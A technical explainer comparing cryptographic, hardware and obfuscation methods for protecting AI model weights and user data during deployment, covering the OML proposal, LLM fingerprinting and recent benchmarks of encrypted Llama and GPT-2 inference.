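# Cryptographic guarantees and trust assumptions in AI model deployment: when the stronger protection is worth its cost

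## What has to be protected, from whom, and what "perfect" means

A stored AI model consists of a file of learned numbers (the weights) and a description of the arithmetic that combines them (the architecture). Anyone who has both can run the model on an input to get an output, which is called inference. Often one company trained the model, another owns the computers it runs on, and someone else sends in questions or documents. These parties may have little reason to trust each other. Several techniques reduce the trust they need, and the cryptographic ones add by far the most computation. Special chips and deliberately unreadable programs add much less, but they fail if a chip maker makes a mistake or an attacker is more skilled than expected. The practical question is how much extra protection the cryptographic techniques provide, and when it is worth the added computation.

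### The parties and what they stand to lose

The *model owner* is the party whose weights are at risk, the *host* runs the model on its machine, and the *user* sends the inputs. One party can fill two of these roles.

Four things need protection: the weights, the user's inputs and outputs, the owner's control over who may use the model and for how long, and the buyer's ability to verify that the promised model produced the answers.

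These interests collided at the university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, which in March 2025 opened a language model to its staff on its own server, which kept sensitive data in-house. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine with a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor running Llama 3.2-vision 90B, a model whose weights Meta lets others download. The hospital is both host and user, and because the weights are open, no owner needs to keep them secret. Of 91 staff who completed a survey, 55 rated the answers' quality as moderately or extremely satisfactory, but 34 used the free-text box to criticise it, 12 of them over false answers such as invented references.

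Closed models also invent references, so the survey alone doesn't justify buying one. A radiology study, *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, comes closer to justifying it, because the open-weight models it tested did worse than GPT-5.3 Chat, a closed model. But closed models normally run on the vendor's servers. The review *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* points out that sending patient data to outside servers can break hospital policy and privacy laws such as the American HIPAA. A hospital in this position will want to run the closed model on its own server.

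If the hospital asks for that, the model owner has to worry about the hospital's administrators, who control the machine and could copy the weights. Anyone who obtained a copy could keep using it after the contract ended. The owner would also like to keep deciding who may call the model, counting the calls and revoking access, as AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends in a design for such deployments. The hospital has to worry that the owner's software, which will process patient records, might send them out. It also cannot easily tell from the answers whether it got the model it paid for or a smaller, cheaper one. If a cloud company runs the machine instead, both sides have to worry about that company too. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, starts from this three-party situation and has each party treat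 the other two as potential attackers.

NVIDIA, whose chips run much of this work, compares the usual options in a table. Access over the internet protects the owner's model, open weights on the customer's premises protect the customer's data, and NVIDIA's own confidential computing protects both. The last claim is a vendor's description of its own product, and it holds only if certain assumptions about the chips are true.

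Encryption is routine for data at rest (on a disk) and in transit (on a network), but it does not ordinarily protect data in use (during a computation). A processor that multiplies an input by a weight normally needs the actual numbers, so software decrypts them first. Both the patient record and the weights are then unencrypted in the host's memory, where an administrator with full control of an ordinary machine can read them.

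### Perfect, computational and trust-based security

People use "secure", and sometimes "perfectly secure", for three different promises.

*Perfect security* holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The standard example is the one-time pad, which Reyzin's university lecture notes, *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, derive from Claude Shannon's 1949 definition. The message m is a string of n bits, and the key k is a string of n bits chosen uniformly at random. The ciphertext c is m ⊕ k, where ⊕ compares the two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Computing c ⊕ k recovers the message.

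Take the message 1011 and the key 0110. The ciphertext is 1101. An attacker who sees 1101 can try all sixteen keys, but that is no help: key 0110 gives 1011, key 1101 gives 0000, key 0010 gives 1111, and so on through every four-bit message, once each. In general, for any message and any ciphertext exactly one key connects them, so each ciphertext turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ whatever the message was. Shannon's condition follows. For every guess g and every ciphertext c,

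Pr[m = g | ciphertext is c] = Pr[m = g].

In words, seeing the ciphertext leaves the attacker's chance of guessing right exactly where it was.

A one-time pad's key has to be as long as the message and can be used only once. If two messages are encrypted under the same key, an attacker can combine the ciphertexts so that the key cancels, leaving m₁ ⊕ m₂, which reveals where the messages differ. Shannon also proved that no perfectly secret scheme can use a shorter key. If there are fewer keys than possible messages, decrypting a ciphertext under every key must miss at least one message, which the attacker can then rule out. The Magdeburg model has about 90 billion parameters. At two bytes each, that makes 180 gigabytes, so shipping it under a one-time pad would take another 180 gigabytes of secret random key, good for one shipment. The host would still have to decrypt the model to run it.

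Any less demanding scheme has to assume a limit on the attacker's computing power, as Reyzin concludes. This is *computational security*, and nearly all cryptography in use relies on it. With a 128-bit key, an attacker can in principle try all 2¹²⁸ possibilities, but at a trillion tries a second that takes about 10¹⁹ years. An attacker might find a faster method, so cryptographers try to prove that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve some well-studied mathematical problem, which they assume is hard. A precise hardness assumption states that, on problems of size n, no algorithm that runs for time t succeeds with probability greater than ε. Nobody can currently prove such statements for the problems that cryptography uses, so a security proof is only as good as its assumption. *Cryptographic Assumptions* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2015) proposes a way to sort safe assumptions from unsafe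 ones. Its governing principle is that an assumption should be independent of the construction it supports, because assuming outright that a new scheme is secure would prove very little.

The lecture notes *Multiparty secure computation* describe cryptography as "replacing trust with mathematics", which is the right way to read a claim that a method needs "no external trust". The user need not rely on any outside person, company or device to behave well. The security is computational rather than perfect, so an attacker with unlimited computing power, or just a new algorithm for the underlying problem, would still break it. The user also has to rely on their own device and on the correctness of the encryption software.

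*Trust-based security* holds as long as some claim about people, companies or devices is true, such as that a chip maker has kept its signing keys secret, that two companies will not pool their data, or that the likely attackers lack the skill to unpick a scrambled program. These claims can be reasonable, but they are hard to check. A hardness assumption concerns a public problem that any mathematician may try to solve, and decades of failed attempts are some evidence that it is hard. A chip's inner workings are much harder to inspect. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that trust in the protected parts of server processors rests on the vendors' documentation and on researchers who hunt for flaws. When it appeared, none of the main platforms had gone through Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating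 security products.

### What the attacker is willing and able to do

Attackers differ first in what they are willing to do. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. A semi-honest hospital would run the owner's software as delivered but secretly save whatever passed through memory. A *malicious* party does anything that helps it, including swapping in altered software. *The Round Complexity of Secure Computation Against Covert Adversaries* (Choudhuri, Goyal and Jain, 2020) studies an intermediate case, the *covert* party, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. A hospital with a contract and a reputation to lose is probably covert, if it cheats at all.

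Secrecy and correctness are separate properties. A host that computes on encrypted inputs may be unable to read them and still run the wrong model on them. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) notes that a typical scheme for computing on encrypted data hides the data but cannot by itself ensure that the host performed the right operations. The paper comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body for trusted hardware, and such schemes are that hardware's main cryptographic rival.

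Attackers also differ in what they can reach. ANSSI sorts them into four types: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. The first two can work remotely, through software. An attacker with physical access can tap the wires between processor and memory, or try to extract keys from the chip.

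It is unclear how much protection trusted hardware offers against physical attack. In 2022 the Confidential Computing Consortium said the technology should address basic physical attacks, such as monitoring those wires, but excluded invasive ones with electron microscopes. ANSSI found in 2025 that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. The Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) is more cautious than its 2022 paper, stating that the technology does not stop all physical attacks and depends in part on the physical security of the data centre. A remote party may not know which data centre that is, because the statement a chip signs about its hardware and software does not identify the operator, as *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) observes.

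ANSSI advises anyone who fears targeted attacks by a cloud provider to choose a provider they trust or use their own hardware. A hospital can protect its records this way, but the advice doesn't help a model owner whose weights will be in the hospital's server room, because the owner is worried about the hospital itself, which controls physical access to the servers.

### Four ways to protect a computation

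*Fully homomorphic encryption* (FHE) lets a machine compute on data without decrypting it, so the host returns an encrypted answer that only the user can open. Its security depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) puts the slowdown for homomorphic methods at up to 10,000 times.

*Secure multi-party computation* (MPC) lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Some protocols are perfectly secure, but only if fewer than half of the parties collude (fewer than a third if the colluding parties are malicious), so even their "perfect" security depends on a trust assumption.

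A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a chip designed to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's operator. Using one is called confidential computing. Chrapek and colleagues measured a small throughput loss of 4 to 8 per cent on H100 processors, but they note that TEEs lack the formal guarantees of FHE and MPC.

*Obfuscation* rewrites a program or its weights so that it still works but is hard to understand or copy. The forms efficient enough for practical use depend on attackers lacking the skill or patience to undo them.

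### When the stronger protection pays

ANSSI recommends confidential computing only where the expected security benefit exceeds the development cost. The same reasoning works for any pair of protections. Let p₁ be the yearly probability of a loss under the weaker protection and p₂ the probability under the stronger one, L the size of the loss, and C₁ and C₂ the yearly costs. The stronger protection pays when

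(p₁ − p₂) × L > C₂ − C₁.

The probabilities, loss and running costs in this example are invented. A hospital sends records to a model on another company's machine. The chance of a serious leak is 2 per cent a year with a TEE and 0.1 per cent with FHE. A leak costs $20 million, so the reduction in risk is worth 0.019 × $20 million, or $380,000 a year. When the TEE service costs $100,000 a year, FHE is worth buying only below $480,000, or 4.8 times as much. At 10,000 times as much, FHE would cost about $1 billion a year, which even a certain leak every year would not justify. If the sensitive step is instead a small lookup that costs $10 a year to run, FHE at 10,000 times that costs $100,000. With the same risks and the same loss from a leak, FHE is then well worth buying, because there is much less computation to protect.

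The running cost is easy to measure on a test machine, but the probabilities are much harder to estimate. The rate of past break-ins is a poor guide to p₁, because one newly published attack can expose every chip of a given type at once. p₂ isn't zero either, because software has bugs and an attacker can store ciphertext today in the hope of breaking it later. The difference between p₁ and p₂ also shrinks if the thief has another way in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of insecure backups of the weights, which would defeat even the most careful protection of the running model.

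The size of the loss is also uncertain, and other people may bear part of it. Nobody can take back leaked model weights or medical records. A hospital that counts only its own fines and legal bills will leave out most of what its patients lose.

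## The OML proposal: one goal built with obfuscation, hardware and cryptography

Researchers at Princeton University, the AI company Sentient and other institutions have proposed OML (open-access, monetizable and loyal) as an alternative to both open weights and access over the internet. Anyone could download an OML model and run it on their own machine, but every input would need the owner's permission. A hospital could then keep patient records in its own server room while the model's owner charged for each question. The researchers worked out versions with obfuscation, TEEs and FHE, so the three can be compared on the same task.

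They also have a commercial interest in the result. According to Cheng's 2025 slides, *OML*, the proposal first appeared in September 2024 as the white paper of Sentient, a "Crypto-AI startup". That *Whitepaper* also describes the Sentient Protocol, a system for governing, owning and earning money from OML models. The Sentient Foundation (2026) calls itself a nonprofit, but its funding programme invests in startups as well as giving grants, and the foundation lists a family of OML models among Sentient's achievements.

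### A permission for every input

Let M be the original model and x an input. The user computes h(x), a short string that identifies the input, and sends it to the owner. The owner holds a secret key k and returns a permission token

p = σ(h(x), k),

normally for a fee. The published model, M_oml, takes both x and p. Because the token depends on the input, a token for one question is no use for another.

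Three quantities measure how well a version of OML works. Let d be the distance between two outputs, where 0 means they are identical.

- Fidelity: with a valid token, the output of M_oml should be within a distance ε_utility of M(x). Ideally ε_utility is 0.
- Degradation: without a valid token, the output should be at least ε_robust away from M(x). The larger this is, the less an unauthorised user gets.
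- Overhead: ε_overhead is the extra computation compared with running M unprotected.

There are also two security requirements. The user must not be able to forge a token, or to extract from the file a model that works without one. The user can inspect and edit everything in the file, and can also buy tokens honestly and keep the answers. (With enough answers a user can train a copy of any model, so every version needs some limit on queries.)

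A "loyal" model here is one that gives a proper answer only if the owner has approved the use in advance. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, uses the word more broadly, for a model that a community owns, controls and aligns with its values.

### Why a simple check fails

The obvious design is a program that checks the token, then returns the model's output M(x) if the token is valid and noise if it isn't. The token could be a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify with a public key.

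Forging the signature is infeasible, but a user who can edit the file can delete the check or make it always report a valid signature. They can also copy the weights, which are stored unencrypted next to the check, into another program. Cheng lists removal, modification and counterfeiting as the three ways to attack an OML model, and a signature prevents only counterfeiting. Making the weights useless without the check is harder.

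### Obfuscation, hardware and encryption

In the obfuscated version, the owner inserts copies of the check at random places between the model's layers, where the result (1 for valid, 0 for invalid) enters the arithmetic. The owner also changes the activation function, a simple operation that a network applies to the numbers passing between layers. A common one, ReLU, computes max(z, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero. The OML version computes max(z, 1 − v), where v is the result of the check. With a valid token, v is 1 and the function works as ordinary ReLU. With an invalid token, every number below 1 becomes 1, which erases the differences between numbers such as −2, 0.3 and 0.8 and makes the model's answer worse. The owner then shuffles the program's structure, adds code that does nothing, disguises the constants and compiles everything into machine code.

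All this adds little computation, although OML's designers acknowledge that heavier obfuscation slows the model more. The scheme is vulnerable because attackers know that the correct value of v is 1. They can watch the program run to look for the places where v enters, and if they find them, set it to 1 everywhere. The designers expect a dedicated team to break the scheme eventually. They prove that an ideal form of obfuscation would be enough, but it is far too slow for large models.

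The TEE version encrypts both the weights and the program that checks tokens. The user loads them into a TEE on their own machine, and the chip signs an attestation of which program is running. The TEE receives the decryption key only if that program is the one the owner published. The user then passes in x and the token, and the program runs the model only if the token is valid. It can also count queries and stop at a limit. Editing out the check no longer works, because the altered program would fail attestation. An administrator who copies the protected memory gets only ciphertext. The owner has to trust the chip maker's design and trust the chip maker to protect its own keys.

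OML's designers wrote that the TEE version was impractical for large models because graphics processors with TEEs were not yet commercially available. Cheng repeats this in the 2025 slides, but it was out of date by then, as Chrapek and colleagues' tests on H100 processors show. The TEE version is therefore a much stronger candidate than the proposal suggests.

With FHE, the file contains no check for an attacker to remove. The owner generates a public key for encryption and a secret key for decryption, encrypts every weight, and publishes the encrypted weights along with the arithmetic that combines them. The user encrypts x with the same public key, runs the model entirely on ciphertexts, and sends the encrypted answer to the owner with a token. If the token is valid, the owner decrypts the answer and sends it back.

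Take a "model" with the single weight 3, which multiplies its input by that weight. A user with the input 5 multiplies an encryption of 3 by an encryption of 5 and gets an encryption of 15, without seeing the 3. The owner decrypts the 15. (In this tiny case the user can divide by 5 and recover the weight. A model with billions of weights gives away far less per answer.)

The designers estimate that FHE makes computation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, and Cheng estimates around 1,000. An answer that normally takes ten seconds would take almost three hours at the lower figure and more than eleven days at the higher one. FHE also leaves the model's architecture visible. Some FHE schemes work only on integers, which forces the owner to round the weights and may make the model less accurate. Cheng describes this as a limit of FHE in general, but the CKKS scheme computes on approximate real numbers.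 A related technique, functional encryption, would let the user read the answer without the owner's help, but it works only for a small set of functions.

A mixed version, which the designers call Melange, splits the model in two. The owner encrypts a small part or puts it in a TEE, and obfuscates the rest. An attacker who undoes the obfuscation still has to rebuild the small part by buying answers and training a replacement, which costs

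price per query × number of queries + cost of training.

If the replacement took 5 million answers at one cent each (invented numbers), the attacker would spend $50,000 before any training. The owner can raise this cost by protecting more of the model, but that also slows it for honest users. The number of answers needed is hard to predict, because an attacker who starts from a similar public model may need far fewer than one who starts from nothing.

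### Fingerprints: catching misuse afterwards

OML 1.0, the version built into the Sentient Protocol, gives the host ordinary working weights. It is designed to catch hosts that break their licence, but it doesn't prevent misuse, so Cheng describes it as OML "without Loyalty".

The owner makes up secret pairs of a question and an unusual answer, called fingerprints, and trains the model to give those answers. Companies that want to offer the model to the public sign a licence, put down a deposit, and agree to request a token for every query they serve. Inspectors posing as ordinary customers then ask the secret questions. If the secret answer comes back and there is no record of a token for that query, the company has broken the licence and loses its deposit.

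Suppose a host skips the token for a fraction a of its queries, and inspectors ask n secret questions. Each question has a chance 1 − a of falling on a query for which the host did request a token. If the questions are independent, the chance of catching the host at least once is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If a host skips one query in ten, 50 questions give a 99.5 per cent chance of catching it. If it skips one in a hundred, 50 questions give only about a 40 per cent chance, and 500 give 99.3 per cent. A host that skips one in a thousand still has a 61 per cent chance of going undetected after 500 questions.

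The formula assumes that every fingerprint still works, but many stop working in ordinary use. OML's designers tested this with Mistral 7B, a small open language model. After further training on a standard set of 50,000 instructions, 712 of 1,024 fingerprints survived. When they started with eight times as many fingerprints (8,192), only 1,171 survived. If half of the fingerprints have stopped working, 500 questions have a 92 per cent chance of catching the one-in-a-hundred host, down from 99.3 per cent.

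Hosts also often add their own instructions to a customer's question, such as a request to answer cheerfully. In tests with ten such instructions, only 62 per cent of 1,024 fingerprints worked. Training the model on similar instructions raised this to 99 per cent but lowered the model's average benchmark score from 0.55 to 0.46. A version of Mistral already trained to follow instructions showed no such drop.

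In the worst case, each fingerprint also works only once, because the host recognises it after an inspector tests it and blocks it from then on. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, a follow-up with co-authors from Sentient. They therefore looked for a way to add many more fingerprints, and fitted 24,576 into Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of performance. For each secret question, they rank the possible next words by probability, exclude the most likely ones that together make up 80 per cent of the probability, and choose the answer at random from the next three. The answer is uncommon but sensible, so the model needs little retraining to learn it.

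The drawback of a sensible answer is that an innocent model might give it too. Nasery and colleagues show that if the secret answer is a random choice among k words, an unrelated model matches it with a probability of at most 1/k. Suppose the owner tests M fingerprints and makes an accusation if more than m of them match. The chance of a false accusation is then at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

With k = 3, M = 100 and m = 60, this is less than one in a million. But the owner now needs more than 60 matches. The detection formula assumes that one is enough, so it greatly overstates the chance of detection for fingerprints of this kind.

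Two hosts whose copies carry different fingerprints can also collude by putting every question to both copies and refusing to answer when the copies disagree. OML's designers respond by sharing fingerprints between copies. To withstand two colluding hosts, the owner divides the copies into three groups and makes three fingerprints, each missing from a different group. Any two copies then share at least one fingerprint and agree on its secret answer. This works against hosts that refuse to answer, or take a majority vote, when their copies disagree. For hosts that may use any strategy, the designers' scheme needs several fingerprints for every possible coalition, and 1,000 copies allow about 166 million coalitions of three.

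The strongest evidence against relying on fingerprints comes partly from the same researchers. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes and completely bypassed them all, while the models remained useful.

Even an unbreakable fingerprint would do little in the hospital case, because a hospital that runs the model only for its own staff offers no public service for inspectors to query. Cheng also points out that the owner cannot revoke access once a host has the weights.

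### What "no extra trust" leaves out

OML's designers rate the five versions as follows.

| Version | When the owner has control | Resistance to a user who can inspect the file | Overhead | Readiness | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Before use, partial | Low | Negligible | Immediate | Obscurity |
| TEE | Before use, strong | Strong | Moderate | Rising | Trust in hardware |
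| Cryptography (FHE) | Before use, strong | Strong | Very high | Limited | "No extra trust" |
| Melange | Before use, strong | Partial | Partial | Immediate | The assumptions of all its parts |
| OML 1.0 | After use | Partial | Low | Immediate | Economic deterrence |

"No extra trust" is a reasonable description of the owner's position. If the hardness assumption holds and the owner handles decryption safely, the weights stay secret without relying on a chip maker or on attackers' lack of skill. The phrase doesn't fit the user's position well, because the owner holds the decryption key.

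*Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) describes the typical arrangement, in which the client creates the keys and the server has the model unencrypted. In OML the owner creates the keys, so the encryption protects the weights from the user but not the user's data from the owner.

If a hospital used an FHE version of OML to summarise a patient's record, the owner would decrypt the summary and could read it. In one variant the owner also encrypts the input, so the hospital would have to send the owner the record itself. In a second, more detailed table, the designers rate the cryptographic version "no" for user privacy. They suggest adding a TEE on the owner's side, but the hospital would then have to trust a chip maker.

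The hospital could instead hide the summary by adding secret random numbers to it while it was still encrypted, and subtracting them after the owner decrypted it, much like a one-time pad. But then the owner could not tell what it was decrypting, which would be dangerous for the owner.

The published file consists of ciphertexts that the owner's key can open. A user could submit one of the encrypted weights in place of an answer, and an owner that decrypted whatever it received would hand over the weight. Worse, a user may be able to get the secret key. In one early FHE scheme a ciphertext is a pair (c₀, c₁), and decryption computes

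c₀ + c₁ · s (mod t),

where s is the secret key and t is a fixed number. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, explain what happens if an attacker submits the pair (0, 1). The answer is s (mod t), which for suitable settings is the key itself. With it, the user could decrypt every weight and would never need another token.

An owner could refuse to decrypt that pair, but Viand and colleagues point out that many schemes also publish encryptions of functions of the secret key, which look like any other ciphertext. *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) demonstrates an attack on BFV, a newer scheme, that also recovers the key with a single decryption. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) notes that an attacker can recover the key without seeing the decrypted answer, just by learning whether decryption succeeded or failed. These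 papers mostly consider a dishonest server attacking a client that holds the key, whereas in OML the user could attack the owner.

The permission token does not solve this problem because it shows only that the user has permission for input x, not that the submitted ciphertext is the model's answer to x. The owner also needs proof of that, which the OML design includes only as an option.

The owner could check by decrypting the input, running the original model on it and comparing the answers. This takes at most a thousandth of the computation the user has done. But the owner would then have seen the input and produced the answer itself, so the user might as well have used an ordinary online service.

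A cryptographic proof could avoid this, but such proofs are still practical only for tiny models. In *Batch, Pack, and Prove*, Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (2026) tested their method in November 2026 on networks with 30 inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs, processing 4,096 inputs at a time. Producing one part of the proof took 1.4 to 5.9 minutes on a single processor thread. Another part was about 160 MiB, down from as much as 6.5 GiB with an earlier technique. The method does not yet hide the prover's secret data, a feature the researchers leave to future work. OML would need it, because the owner's key also decrypts the user's input. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* uses trusted hardware to certify the encrypted computation instead, which is less demanding but again requires trusting a chip.

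The user cannot tell whether the owner has decrypted the answer honestly. This undermines one of the more practical ideas in Cheng's slides, which is to use OML only for settling disputes. Users would normally use the owner's online service and would run the OML version only if they suspected a wrong answer. Even FHE would then be feasible, because if it took 100,000 times the normal computation and users checked one answer in 100,000, the total computation would only double. But an owner that gave a false answer online could give the same false answer when asked to decrypt. The user would need a proof of correct decryption, which Cascudo and colleagues mention as an existing technique.

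Finally, the owner has to be available for every answer. This is true of every version that requires a token in advance, but with FHE the user can't read even a result they have already computed until the owner decrypts it. If the owner goes out of business or refuses to cooperate, the downloaded file is useless. Cheng suggests that a program on a blockchain, or a group of parties computing together, could take over the owner's role. A public blockchain program can't keep a decryption key secret on its own, so several parties would have to share the key. The owner would then have to trust them not to pool their shares and decrypt the weights.

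## Running a language model on encrypted text

OML's designers could only estimate how much FHE would slow a model down. In 2026, several research groups ran language models on encrypted prompts and timed them, using the CKKS (Cheon-Kim-Kim-Song) scheme. In their setup, one company owns and hosts the model, and the user holds the key so that the company can't read the prompt. In OML, the model owner holds the key.

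### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

CKKS encrypts a list of numbers into one ciphertext, with each number in its own slot, and a common setting provides 32,768 slots. Most of the groups tested Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, fills 16 ciphertexts.

The host can add another list to the encrypted one or multiply the two, slot by slot. It can also rotate the list, which shifts every number by the same number of slots and wraps those that pass one end around to the other. The host needs rotation to combine numbers in different slots.

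Suppose the user encrypts (2, 5, 1, 4), and the host wants to multiply these numbers by its weights 4, 1, 3 and 2 and add up the results. Multiplying slot by slot gives (8, 5, 3, 8). Rotating this list by two slots gives (3, 8, 8, 5), and adding the two lists gives (11, 13, 11, 13). Rotating that by one slot and adding again gives (24, 24, 24, 24), so every slot holds the answer, 24. The host knows its own weights but sees none of the other numbers. Multiplying by a matrix takes many such sums.

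CKKS limits how many multiplications the host can do in a row. It stores each number as an integer by multiplying it by a large scale. With a scale of 1,000, it would store 1.5 as 1,500 and 2.2 as 2,200. Their product, 3,300,000, contains the scale twice, so the host divides by 1,000 to get 3,300, which stands for 3.3. The arithmetic wraps around at a very large number, the modulus, as a clock does at twelve. Each division also shrinks the modulus, until it is too small for another multiplication. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses settings that allow 13 multiplications in a row. A larger modulus would allow more, but would weaken the encryption unless the ciphertexts grew as well.

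Encryption adds a little random noise to the last digits. The noise makes every answer approximate, and it also hides the data, provided a lattice problem called Ring-LWE is hard to solve.

Bootstrapping makes room for more multiplications. The host first reinterprets the used-up ciphertext under the original, large modulus. The ciphertext then holds m + q · I instead of the message m, where q is the small modulus that was left and I is an unknown whole number. Taking the remainder on division by q would recover m, but the host can't compute a remainder with additions and multiplications. Instead, it uses a polynomial that approximates a sine wave, which repeats at regular intervals as remainders do. In Kanpak and Unat's system, a bootstrap itself uses 14 levels of multiplication and takes about a thousand times as long as a single multiplication.

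Rotation and bootstrapping need extra keys, which the user derives from the secret key and sends to the host. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the total size of these keys at 10 to 50 GB for machine-learning programs. The keys encrypt functions of the secret key under that same key. Kanpak and Unat point out that publishing them safely requires a further assumption, which nobody has derived from the hardness of Ring-LWE.

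### Replacing everything with polynomials

Using additions and multiplications, the host can compute only polynomials, such as 3x² + 2x. Most of a language model is matrix multiplication, which needs only these two operations. But softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, needs exponentials and a division. Normalisation divides by a square root, and activation functions such as SiLU aren't polynomials either. The host has to replace each of these functions with a polynomial that approximates it closely enough.

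A polynomial is close only within a limited range. The polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 approximates the exponential function. At x = 1 it gives 2.67 instead of 2.72, but at x = 10 it gives 228 instead of 22,026. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, use a standard bound to describe the problem. If h is half the width of the range and τ is the largest acceptable error, a polynomial of degree

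h · (C/τ)^(1/s)

is enough, where C and s depend on how smooth the function is. Under this bound, a range twice as wide calls for twice the degree, and a higher degree takes more multiplications.

The ranges are wide because a few of a language model's internal numbers are far larger than the rest. Some of these outliers come from special tokens at the start of a text. For these, the host can put a fixed, public prefix before the prompt and compute its effect in advance without encryption. Other outliers recur at the same positions in the list of numbers. The host can spread out these large values by mixing the positions together, and can build the mixing into the weights beforehand. Fan and colleagues then measure the remaining ranges on sample texts and add a safety margin. An unusual prompt could still produce a number outside the range, and the polynomial's output might then be badly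 wrong.

For softmax, the host shrinks the scores first and corrects for this afterwards. For example, softmax turns the scores 4 and 0 into 0.982 and 0.018. The host divides the scores by 4, which gives 1 and 0, and computes their exponentials, 2.718 and 1. It then squares both and divides each by the sum of the squares, which gives 0.881 and 0.119. Repeating the squaring and dividing gives 0.982 and 0.018. The polynomial that approximates the exponential now has to be accurate only between 0 and 1, but each round of squaring and dividing uses up multiplications. Most layers of Llama-3-8B need two rounds, and the last layer needs five.

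These approximations need not make the model noticeably worse. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) replaced the functions in Llama-3-8B with polynomials. The modified model recognised paraphrases with 71.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.3 per cent for the original, and predicted Wikipedia text equally well.

Choosing the next token is harder to approximate. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the simplest rule picks the highest. Finding the highest requires comparisons, which are not polynomials, and the host must not learn which token is chosen. Kanpak and Unat repeatedly transform the encrypted scores until the highest is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. The host then multiplies the result by the model's table of tokens to get the encrypted list of numbers for the chosen token, which it adds to the text for the next round.

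Choosing the next token under encryption adds little computing time. *MOAI* (2026) reports that choosing among Llama-3-8B's 128,256 tokens takes 2.5 seconds of GPU time, averaged over a batch of inputs. Accuracy is harder to achieve, because a small error can change which token is chosen when two scores are nearly equal. Kanpak and Unat tested nanoGPT, a tiny model that writes one character at a time, with one prompt of each length from 40 to 52 tokens. The encrypted model chose the same tokens as the unencrypted one at every length except 48. In longer runs, it matched 24 of 24 tokens on one prompt, 16 of 16 on another and only 5 of 8 on a third.

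The host also can't see when the model has finished its answer, so the user has to fix the number of tokens in advance, pay for all of them, and discard any that come after the answer ends.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Researchers have run neural networks on encrypted data since at least *CryptoNets* in 2016. In 2025, THOR ran BERT-base, a small model that classifies text but does not write it, on encrypted text in 602 seconds using one A100, an older NVIDIA graphics processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran THOR's published program on the same type of processor in 24.6 seconds, just by organising the computation better.

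A language model generates text in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt in one pass through its layers, then produces the answer one token at a time, with another pass for each token. Cerium, Fan and colleagues' Themis, and TurboFHE all run the first stage on Llama-3-8B.

Cerium's main difficulty was memory. Before the host can multiply ciphertexts by its weights, it has to convert the weights into the same polynomial form, which expands them from about 16 GB to 112 TB. Jayashankar and colleagues arranged the weights in repeating patterns and stored each pattern once, which reduced the total to 982 GB. TurboFHE, a program that plans how to divide the work among several GPUs, measures how long each step and transfer takes on a given machine and then searches for a fast arrangement.

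Cachemir, by Yu and colleagues, speeds up the second stage. For every earlier token, a model needs two lists of numbers called keys and values (unrelated to encryption keys), which ordinary services save instead of recomputing for each new token. Cachemir does the same with encrypted lists, but it receives each new token from outside the encrypted computation.

Kanpak and Unat's system, AR-HE, is the only one of the five that generates text without the user's help. The user sends an encrypted prompt, goes offline and later collects an encrypted answer. AR-HE runs GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The first version needed 11,751 bootstraps for each new token. Skipping bootstraps whose results could not affect the answer cut the count to 10,023. Packing several half-empty ciphertexts into one before each bootstrap cut it to 2,535, and saving the keys and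 values cut it to 1,072. The time per new token fell from 4,715 to 544 seconds.

| Source | System and model | What the time covers | GPUs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Cerium, Llama-3-8B | Reading 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 370 |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Cerium, Llama-3-8B | Reading 128 tokens | 8 B200 | 43 |
| Fan and colleagues | Themis, Llama-3-8B | Reading 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366.4 |
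| You and colleagues | TurboFHE, Llama-3-8B | Reading 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 94.5 |
| You and colleagues | TurboFHE, Llama-3-8B | Reading 128 tokens | 8 H100 | 25.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | Cachemir, Llama-3-8B | One more token, supplied from outside | 1 A100 | 97 |
| Kanpak and Unat | AR-HE, GPT-2 small | Reading 32 tokens and choosing the first new one | 1 H100 | 4,630 |
| Kanpak and Unat | AR-HE, GPT-2 small | Writing one more token | 1 H100 | 544 |

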